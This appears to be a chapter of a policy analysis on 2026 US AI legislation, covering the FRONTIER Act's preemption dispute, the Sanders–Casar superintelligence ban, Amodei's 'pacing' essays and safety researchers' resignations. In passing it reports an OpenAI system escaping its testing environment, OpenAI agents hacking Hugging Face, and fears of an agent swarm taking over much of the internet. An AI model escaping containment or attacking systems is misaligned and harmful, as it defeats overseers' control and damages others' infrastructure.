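On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress opposing the preemption clause. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort. *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Moore's office, says they worked with ARI on it. The letter, quoted in MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, warned that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". This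 was accurate about laws on discrimination, privacy and copyright, for which the draft offered no equivalent, but wrong about catastrophic risk, where the federal rules would have been stronger than most of the state laws they replaced.

Two days later, Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups, including the service workers' union SEIU and the Consumer Federation of America, asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), they acknowledged that it had "some worthwhile provisions", including transparency rules for the largest developers. They argued that Congress could pass those provisions separately at any time and should not have to accept a ban on state regulation in exchange. This argument is less convincing because Congress had passed no comparable AI safety law, and Obernolte had spent months looking for a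 Democrat who would accept preemption at all.

The Alliance for Secure AI gave a more mixed response. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the draft for being bipartisan and for dealing with catastrophic risk and loss of control. He also defended the use of private auditors, saying it would be riskier not to rely on them. But he opposed preemption, because a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". His position was close to Bullock's, though Bullock spent more time on how to fix the draft.

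These groups shared a goal for different reasons, much as Stix and Maas had recommended for the two sides of the ethics dispute. Unions worried about workers, children's groups about chatbots, and ARI about losing the only AI safeguards in force. Such a coalition can form quickly when its members oppose the same clause, but they may split once the clause changes.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away state laws "for nothing in return", but industry requests to weaken its audits suggest that they would give the public something. NetChoice, a trade group that liked the draft overall, complained about its "aggressive auditing regime" and said its data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets.

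### What changed in seven weeks

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. They kept the parts of the draft that dealt with the most advanced models, left out the sections on schools, workers and research, and rewrote much of what remained. The main differences were these:

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Any law specifically regulating the development of an AI model | New duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports |
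| How long | Three years | No end date |
| Companies covered | Revenue above $500 million | Anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with heavier duties for larger companies |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency power over a model | None | Commerce Department can suspend or restrict it |
| Whistleblower protection | Included | Absent |

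The new bill also protected state laws on children, companies that use AI, and state government purchasing. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's emergency power lets the secretary of commerce restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company if the secretary finds that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the government must justify the order. No other federal official may restrict a model on these grounds, so the section limits the executive branch as well as companies.

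*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay crossposted from the Canary Institute, points out that the change in coverage closed a loophole in the June draft, under which a company with billions in investment but no revenue could have trained a dangerous model without any obligation to the government. The essay also criticises the new office's lack of its own funding and of any power to investigate what companies reported.

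Many people who had criticised the draft now praised the bill. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, collects their reactions. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", while noting some remaining flaws. Leicht thought it was worth pursuing because outside evaluation would quickly build government expertise and show officials how companies used models internally. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said it was "meaningfully better" than the draft and a step in the right direction, with some important issues left to settle.

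Sponsors' offices tend to pick flattering quotations, and this one quoted the Canary Institute's founder on the speed and quality of the revision but left out the institute's criticisms. The release did keep several reservations, including Calvin's. Encode's position had clearly changed since May, when it urged Trahan not to co-sponsor a preemption bill. In July it welcomed a bill that preempted less.

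Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also shifted its position, but not as far. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, its president, Brad Carson, said the sponsors had fixed some of the critical problems but not others. He objected that state laws would lose their force immediately, although he expected the federal system of private auditors to take years to set up. He also said that the preemption clause had no end date, and that loose drafting might let courts apply it to laws protecting patients and consumers. The bill, he said, gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. He also worried that a company could still decide for itself that the benefits of a risky model justified releasing it.

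The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute also raised the first of these problems, and wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. It called the bill the strongest federal proposal yet, but it was asking for the same amendment as a group that demanded critical changes. Their positions would differ in practice only if the sponsors refused the amendment. The Canary Institute found a related gap. The bill did not tie preemption to the federal rules, so if a court struck those rules down, the ban on state laws would remain with no federal rules in their place.

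Whether the revised preemption clause was better than the original depends partly on how far ahead a group looks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the June clause would have stopped states from passing ten useful laws a year for three years, and that the July clause would stop only two a year but never expire. The July clause would take 15 years to block the same total of 30 laws. Someone who expects the greatest danger before 2030 should therefore much prefer the July clause, while someone who expects states to be regulating AI for decades has a good reason to insist on an end date, as ARI did.

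### The November proposal

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July version of the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In November, Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and on the 19th Trahan published an outline of a new version. It would make the federal law a minimum standard instead of a maximum, so state laws that protect people more would survive. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

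Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the rewrite would also require more incident reports and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. On the same day, two Democrats and a Republican published the outline of another AI safety bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Both proposals are far more modest than the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, which would outlaw superintelligence.

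A floor removes most of the June objection, since a state that wanted stricter audits could require them. It also raises the question, posed in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours, but only from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, while the federal law allows 72 hours and covers more companies. The state law would be stricter on timing but weaker on coverage. If the bill does not specify how to compare the two laws, judges will have to decide which is more protective.

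The bigger difficulty is political. Under the June draft, industry would accept audits in return for one national rulebook. Under a floor, companies would have to accept the audits and might still face different rules in each state, so they have much less reason to support it. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the president can veto a bill. Trahan's new version is better for the groups that opposed her in June, but it may have less chance of becoming law.

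In the latest public argument, on 1 December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year ban on state laws in the proposed Frontier AI Act, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He seems to have meant the earlier June draft, since the FRONTIER Act has no three-year limit. His general view was close to Bullock's. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and let states handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

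### Whether opposition improved the bill

The best evidence that criticism changed the bill comes from Public Knowledge, a consumer group. In June it opposed the draft because the preemption clause reached too far, but said it was ready to work with the sponsors. The sponsors narrowed the clause, and the group then endorsed the bill. Rep. Lori Trahan said in her office's *ICYMI* that such feedback was "a big reason" for the bill's strength. Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, also credited researchers, experts and civil society in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

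Politicians have good reason to thank a critic who has just come round, so these statements are weaker evidence than they look. They also don't show that the loudest opponents made the difference. In their letter, more than 130 groups asked Congress to reject the draft outright, whereas Bullock and Public Knowledge asked for narrower preemption, which the sponsors delivered. But sponsors have less need to satisfy polite critics when they face no angry opposition, so the petition, the advertisements and the letters may have made Bullock's compromise more attractive even though it appeared in none of them.

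The draft also faced opposition in Congress. On the day it appeared, House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that it did not support the draft. The conservative Republican Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter". Trahan and Obernolte therefore needed votes from members of both parties who disliked the preemption clause, and they might have narrowed it even if no safety group had spoken. They had also said from the start that they expected to revise the draft after hearing from the public.

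Events probably explain some of the other changes. The week the bill was introduced, Americans were reading that one of OpenAI's systems had escaped from its testing environment, and Erin Houchin, another co-sponsor, cited the escape as a reason for the bill. The escape may have helped shorten the reporting deadline, though the sponsors must have written much of the text before then. The emergency power, with its hearings and time limits, looks more like a response to the improvised order against Anthropic in June. In its essay, the Canary Institute guesses that Congress wanted to take back some control from the executive.

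After the criticism, the sponsors also made changes that ARI and its allies disliked. Bullock had thought the draft's whistleblower section too weak, because it protected employees who reported a breach of federal law but not those who reported a serious danger that was legal. Trahan's office had signalled that it might fix this, but the sponsors introduced a bill with no whistleblower section at all. They also removed the end date on preemption in the same revision. If ARI and its allies deserve credit for the narrower clause, they cannot simply disown these changes, since the sponsors may have traded one for the other.

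Dated versions of the text would help to show whether criticism led the sponsors to narrow the clause. If they had already narrowed it before the letters of mid-June, the letters can't have caused the change. Notes from meetings would show which objections the sponsors were answering. On current evidence, criticism probably contributed to the narrower clause, along with the need for votes. Critics who proposed specific changes have better evidence of their influence than those who asked Congress to reject the whole draft.

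### What delay may have cost

By early December, Congress had passed neither version. Opponents caused only part of this delay, possibly a small part. The two sponsors were fairly junior and did not seem to have their leaders' backing. Even in July, when most of the experts approved, Bullock called passing the bill "a pretty heavy lift".

Someone who agreed with Bullock that the June draft would do more harm than good had nothing to lose by blocking it. For someone who thought it modestly useful, the choice depends on each bill's chance of becoming law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the June draft was worth 4 units of safety and had a 30 per cent chance of passing, giving it an expected value of 1.2 units (0.3 × 4). Holding out for an improved bill worth 10 units is worthwhile if that bill has more than a 12 per cent chance of passing, since 0.12 × 10 is also 1.2. That threshold is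 fairly low, but it rises if the improved bill would come too late to prevent some of the harm.

The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write minimum standards and rules for licensing auditors. If Congress passed something similar in the summer of 2027, those rules would be due around the start of 2028, and the first full audits would follow later. Until then, California's law and others like it would still give the public some protection. But the federal government would not license auditors, and it would have to respond to an emergency with the powers it improvised in June.

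Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the Democratic majorities to press for rules on advanced AI, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. If a floor becomes law in 2027, those who refused the June deal will have been right to wait. If Trahan loses her Republican partner and the president vetoes the resulting bill, the July bill, including its ceiling, may prove to have been the best offer available. Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, made a similar argument in July, saying the country needed an imperfect bill that could pass.

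### Opposing a text and opposing its author

ARI went further in its advertisements than in its policy papers. MASSterList's *Keller on states rights and a bizarre AI battle* describes two, backed by a six-figure sum. In one, ARI showed civil rights demonstrations from the 1960s, said that "AI oligarchs" wanted to roll those rights back, and told viewers that Trahan was "taking their side". In the other, it played "Amazing Grace" over headlines about chatbots and suicide, and asked people to call Trahan and tell her not to block state safeguards.

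The second advertisement was emotional and relied on an uncertain reading of the law, since the draft left deployment to the states and nobody knew how courts would treat laws on chatbots. But Trahan could resolve its complaint by changing the clause, and constituents could call to ask her to do so. The first advertisement was about whose side she was on. She had called an earlier plan for a ten-year ban on state AI laws "morally bankrupt", and she was trying to get audits that companies disliked. Evidence that her draft would displace too many laws did not show that she was serving oligarchs.

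Carson's article in the Boston Globe was much fairer. He acknowledged that the draft preserved many state laws and that Trahan was right to want federal standards, then argued that the draft still went too far. Readers of the article could judge the clause for themselves, but people who saw only the first advertisement would have learned to distrust Trahan. They could then distrust her later bills, including any that ARI might want them to support.

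The column said that the advertisements could achieve little except to alienate an ally or warn other Democrats not to work with Republicans. That may have underrated them, since public pressure can make a legislator listen to quieter critics, and Trahan did change the clause. There is no sign that the advertisements drove her away, but she faced only token opposition for re-election. A member in a close race might have decided that AI safety was not worth the trouble, and the groups would then have lost someone who had written a bad clause but could also rewrite the bill.

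By July, ARI was mostly criticising the bill's text. Carson thanked both sponsors by name, and most of his objections were to particular provisions that an amendment could fix. ARI could therefore support a later version without having to explain why it now trusted its author.

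## Slow down, prohibit or resign: the split over superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

Under the FRONTIER Act, companies could keep building more powerful AI if they fulfilled certain duties. Many safety-minded people think nobody should build superintelligence until scientists know how to control it. In late 2025, some of them set out to show which of their colleagues disagreed.

### Two statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, and so did many of their critics. It was easy for all of them to sign because it didn't say what anyone should do.

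The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until the public strongly supports development and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, personally invited the chief executive of every leading US AI company to sign, but none did.

*Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) divides the field into two camps. People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable, usually because of market competition, weak regulation or China, so they want their own company or country to build it first and safely. People in Camp B think racing towards it is a mistake, whatever the reason. Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines, which companies cannot sell until a regulator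 accepts the trial results.

Tegmark thinks most people, including senior decision-makers, have never heard of this distinction. They ask him only whether he is for or against AI. One purpose of the 2025 statement was to make the two camps visible. He doesn't claim that everyone at an AI company belongs to Camp A, and says an employee of a leading company told him that only fear for his career had stopped him from signing. Tegmark invited people with the same fear to promise to sign once a certain number of their colleagues, perhaps five or ten, had promised too.

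One reader agreed that the distinction was real but worried that naming two camps would push people into them. Another proposed a third group, who are unsure whether anyone can align superintelligence or stop the race and want both efforts to have enough money and staff. This is close to Scott Alexander's portfolio. The first reader's worry gained some support when someone else called the third group "fake", saying that almost everyone who claims to belong to it really supports racing.

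Camp B contains people who would never build superintelligence and people who would build it once it was safe. Several commenters thought this disagreement could wait, because both groups want the same thing for the next few years. One said that PauseAI saw itself and Stop AI as on exactly the same team. A month later, after OpenAI locked down its offices, PauseAI US was telling people that it did not work with Stop AI.

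An OpenAI employee made the more practical objection that nobody has an agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what it means to work on it rather than on AI in general. The employee therefore expected a prohibition to make a bad law and to drive development into secrecy. Tegmark answers that experts can settle the wording once there is enough political will for a ban. Another commenter pointed out that the statement need not lead to a law, since biologists halted recombinant DNA research in the 1970s through consensus and moral pressure.

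Some people also objected to the condition about public support. A commenter who had signed the 2023 statement refused to sign this one because seat belt laws and the smallpox vaccine were once unpopular too. Another reader, who leaned towards Camp A, thought the other side had not seriously explained how a worldwide ban could work while Russia was at war and China was threatening Taiwan. This reader would have found a limited agreement, like the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, much more convincing.

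Tegmark's 2023 model with Peter Park favoured complete unity against a much stronger opponent, so his wish to draw a line is surprising in one respect. But in that model, members who stood to lose from the movement's victory had no reason to join in. If Tegmark believes that companies racing to superintelligence are in that position, he loses little by excluding them. He loses more if the line also drives away people who dislike the race but think nobody can stop it.

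### Conflationary alliances

One commenter said the 2025 statement was breaking up a "conflationary alliance". Andrew Critch, who warned against promoting enmity, coined the term for a coalition that forms around a word its members understand differently. His example was "consciousness". People agree that it matters enormously, but describe different things when asked what it is. The ambiguity makes the coalition larger, and its members have a reason to leave the word undefined, because some would leave if it were defined.

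According to the commenter, "AI safety" had come to cover both people who want to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who want to build it.

Having company heads in the coalition made it hard to dismiss the danger of extinction as a fringe belief, and researchers were still citing their signatures on the 2023 statement to answer that charge in 2026. But a politician who wants to support "AI safety" may take advice from a company without realising that others in the coalition regard that company's main project as the danger.

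The ambiguity does little harm when the two camps want the same measure, such as reporting serious accidents. It matters a great deal when the measure is a limit on training, because half the coalition will oppose it. A conflationary alliance is almost the reverse of the incompletely theorised agreements that Stix and Maas recommend, because its members share a word instead of a measure and may want opposite measures.

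### What Amodei means by pacing

In 2026 "pacing" became the new term that nearly everyone could support. Anthropic had raised the idea in June in a post by its co-founder Jack Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro. According to Quartz (2026), they wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the development of the most advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing down, in case that became necessary. Dario Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

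On 12 September Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must actually slow down, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because recursive self-improvement had begun, with AI helping to build its successors. The second was the attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

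He proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei also explains that he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models offer plenty to study, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable argument about laboratory research, but it leaves out the shared safety rules and outside audits that the 2023 pause letter proposed developing during the pause,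 and Amodei was asking for something very similar three and a half years later.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported the essay, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), but it is less clear what they were supporting. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training. Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, wrote in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a rocket engine to the car. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* (2026) complained that the word could mean almost anything without dates attached. No company had named a model it would delay.

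Amodei's second essay supplied some dates. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) gives the details:

- Companies would assess a model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release.
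- Every leading company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to build the next generation for the first 60 to 90 days, except through safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.
- An agency would set thresholds of ability that no model could pass without matching improvements in safety.

Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and planned to move more than 100 extra staff into safety and related work. It adopted its own waiting period, of only 14 days. Amodei called these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments, and admitted that the delay was small in a race where American companies are often only a few months apart.

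### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a much stricter plan, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's first essay. The bill would prohibit superintelligence permanently, rather than until scientists and the public were satisfied, as the 2025 statement proposed. Someone could therefore sign the statement and still oppose the bill.

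Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), differs from Amodei's November proposal as follows:

| | Amodei's proposal | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | None | Developing or deploying superintelligence |
| Temporary limits | Using a much more capable model to build its successors; training or releasing models whose abilities have outrun their safeguards | Advanced AI development |
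| How long | 60 to 90 days or more for the first; until safety catches up for the second | Until a new regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models |
| Who decides | A qualified agency, with help from licensed testers and embedded evaluators | A new cabinet-level agency, advised by a board of experts |
| Other countries | Coordination with China on safety, while keeping controls on chip exports | Agreements and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere |

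A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", meaning the state would dissolve it.

The bill's broad definition of superintelligence is a serious problem. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a much lower bar than greatly exceeding human ability at most kinds of thinking. Amodei already describes AI as surpassing people in one domain after another, so a court might decide that the ban covers models already on sale. The OpenAI employee who called the 2025 statement too vague for law had predicted this kind of problem.

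Sanders and Casar also define superintelligence as a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This definition is much closer to what safety groups fear, but a regulator would need a reliable test to apply it.

Casar may want something narrower. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reported that in November Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Amodei also wants to stop AI from building its successors without human involvement, so the two may now be closer to agreement than their public statements suggest.

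### Who backed what

The bill includes versions of the prohibition on superintelligence and the pause that ControlAI and PauseAI campaign for. But the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) named no safety group as a supporter. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that support for the bill was unclear, partly because the sponsors had not yet released the full text. Groups that want Republican votes might also hesitate to endorse a bill its sponsors present as a fight against "Big Tech oligarchs", although Sanders has some common ground with the right. He and Steve Bannon both oppose new data centres.

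Sanders's office quoted the companies' own promises against them, including Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Anthropic had dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

Many others took public positions on Amodei's proposals, and several thought them too weak. Representative Ro Khanna said the September essay did not go "nearly far enough" and called for a halt to self-improving AI and criminal penalties for companies whose systems break the law. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) also quotes Representative Ted Lieu, who welcomed the outside evaluators but asked Amodei to certify that he could switch his models off.

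In Common Dreams (2026), Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI objected that nothing in the November essay would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. A hypothetical example supports him. A company takes six months to produce each generation of AI and could cut this to one month by leaving the research to its models. With a 90-day wait, each generation would take about four months, making progress 50 per cent faster than now instead of six times as fast. The wait would prevent the extreme acceleration that Amodei fears but allow a substantial one. To hold the company to its current pace, an agency would have to extend the wait to five months.

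Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, argued against approving models one at a time. They said that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so companies might carry on as before with official approval. If they are right, the Sanders–Casar bill has a similar problem, because its new agency would also have to review models once the pause ended. A ban based on something easier to measure, such as computing power, would avoid this problem, although Amodei prefers thresholds based on ability.

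Other critics were more concerned with who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. He did not think an industry in that position should regulate itself. By November Amodei had accepted much of this argument, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

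Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), supported several of the principles, including Amodei's view that federal law should mostly set a floor. He doubted that the risk reports and audits would constrain companies, since a company could probably get by with satisfying only the letter of the rules. He also reported that embedded evaluators were not getting quite the access that companies had promised.

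Mowshowitz then asked whether Amodei would want a pause if it bound everyone. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China paused too. If that reason matters most to him, he and MIRI disagree mainly about whether a treaty is possible. If he would refuse even a worldwide pause, they disagree about how dangerous AI is, which diplomacy would not resolve.

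Governments were also divided. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" on 14 September, according to The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology* (2026), while the president of the European Commission offered to support the companies' efforts. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called pacing an attempt to hold China back. The White House later softened its position, and by late November its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

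### Essays and lobbying

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the November essay was very good but did not believe Anthropic would act on it. He said the company had supported only one federal bill, its own draft, which became public in October. The draft would have overridden some state laws on AI safety and limited the government's power to block a dangerous model.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the company's draft bill in remarks reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the draft turned an earlier policy proposal into legal language at the request of congressional offices, and that it left out some of what Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model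 with dangerous abilities and poor safeguards. Cimino also promised to narrow the clause on state laws.

The idea's newness fairly explains why the waiting period was left out, since Amodei had not yet proposed it, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic asked for preemption, which he had publicly fought in 2025 and opposed again in most areas in November. Cimino answered that some members of Congress would not pass a bill without preemption. That may be true, but a company that starts negotiations with a concession is likely to end up with less than its chief executive says he wants.

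Bullock said the matter could easily be settled if somebody wrote the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and Anthropic said publicly whether it supported the bill. He said if the company put significant resources behind such bills, he would go back to regarding it as basically a good actor.

### Whether to leave

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In posts quoted by Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* (2026), he said that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk", which he called a "hubristic gamble".

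According to The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* (2026), Coxon was optimistic that American companies could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities. He accepted that his departure alone would not slow the race.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that earlier researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time important staff who were still at the company publicly agreed. Hubinger's decision to stay gave Coxon's warning some of its force, because Anthropic could hardly dismiss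 its own head of alignment research as a disgruntled former employee.

Three days later, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) explained why he was joining METR. He wrote that if his former colleagues stopped their work, less conscientious people would take their place, but if they continued, they risked taking part in enormous harm. He thought that governments would never find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening inside them, and that he could help to change this at METR.

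On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, who leads LawZero, appealed to everyone in the same position. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) admits that he spent years playing down the dangers because he loved his work, and asks researchers to consider whether they are doing the same. He argues that companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough. He also rejects the claim that America must get there before China, or one company before another, because none of them is ready to build such systems safely.

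Bengio was also recruiting, telling readers that LawZero and groups like it lacked "time, and people like you". His interest in the answer doesn't make him wrong, and staff who stay have a larger financial interest. Anthropic's stock market listing in November made many of its employees millionaires, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026).

Bengio concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources, which is the most obvious reason to stay. Another reason, from Amodei, is that recruits can influence the companies they turn down. He tells those who chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices to say so to the other companies, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Some jobs also exist only inside the companies. For example, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy at the end of October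 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude (Carlsmith, 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*).

The best reason for safety researchers to stay at AI companies may be that a slowdown would depend on their work. If companies slow down to give safety research time to catch up, much of that research will require access to the newest models, so a six-week delay would achieve very little if the alignment team had resigned.

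### What would happen otherwise

Both sides rely on a guess about who would replace the people who leave. For example, a safety researcher at a company might remove 10 units of risk a year, on an imaginary scale. If her replacement would remove 8, she adds only 2 by staying, and should leave for any outside job where she would add more. If her replacement would remove only 3, she adds 7 by staying, and few outside jobs would let her add as much.

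People sometimes apply this reasoning to only half of their work. A researcher may say that her resignation wouldn't slow the company because it would soon hire someone else. But if she is easy to replace, her successor would also provide most of the benefit of her safety work. To justify staying, she has to be hard to replace in a way that makes AI safer, perhaps because she would object to a reckless decision that her successor would accept. Coxon's case was simpler, since he worked on making models more capable. If he was replaceable, his leaving did little to slow Anthropic, but it also took away little safety work.

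Staff are harder to replace when many leave at once. A company can fill one vacancy in its alignment team within weeks, but not 50. Losing that many could force it to slow down, or leave it running at the same speed with fewer people checking for danger. Resignations can also change the balance of opinion in a team. In a team of 100, for example, 60 might vote to delay a risky model. If 30 of those 60 resign and only a third of their replacements would vote the same way, the number in favour of delay falls to 40, which is no longer a majority.

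Staff could adapt Tegmark's idea of signing only if enough colleagues sign, and promise to resign together unless the company met a condition, such as giving evaluators full access. They would have more influence than one person resigning, and the company would have a chance to change before losing them.

Anthropic builds powerful AI because a less careful company would otherwise lead, and Alexander makes a version of this argument when he imagines a world without Anthropic. American officials say the same about China. The argument depends on how much safer the careful builder would be. If a careful developer had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one 50 per cent, it would be very important for the careful one to lead. If the figures were 40 and 50 per cent, it would matter much less, and the harm from losing time to the race could easily outweigh the benefit of the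 lead. Amodei believes good choices can make the risk very small. Bengio believes nobody is close to that, so he sees little point in helping the most careful company to win.

Nobody can measure those percentages, but the effects of leaving are easier to study. Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned, but he had already signed a statement about pacing in July, so the timing is weak evidence that the resignation influenced him. Emails or drafts from that week might show whether it led him to speak sooner. It would also help to know whether Anthropic filled Coxon's and Benton's posts, how quickly, and with whom.

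### The legal risk of slowing down together

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may be breaking American competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, though each may decide to slow down alone. Benton named this restriction as one of the main obstacles to restraint, and Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination would need the government's help.

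Six days after his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The subscribers cited the company leaders' public support for slowing down as evidence of an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

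The lawsuit's allegations are unproven, and executives who praise the same essay have not necessarily agreed to anything. But the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to create that month. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

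A law that imposes the same waiting period on every company would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey a law have not made a deal with one another. Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's plan for limiting superintelligence within hours of Amodei's November essay. That plan is more likely to run into the problem, because it relies on standards that companies would agree among themselves, with no specific role for the government.
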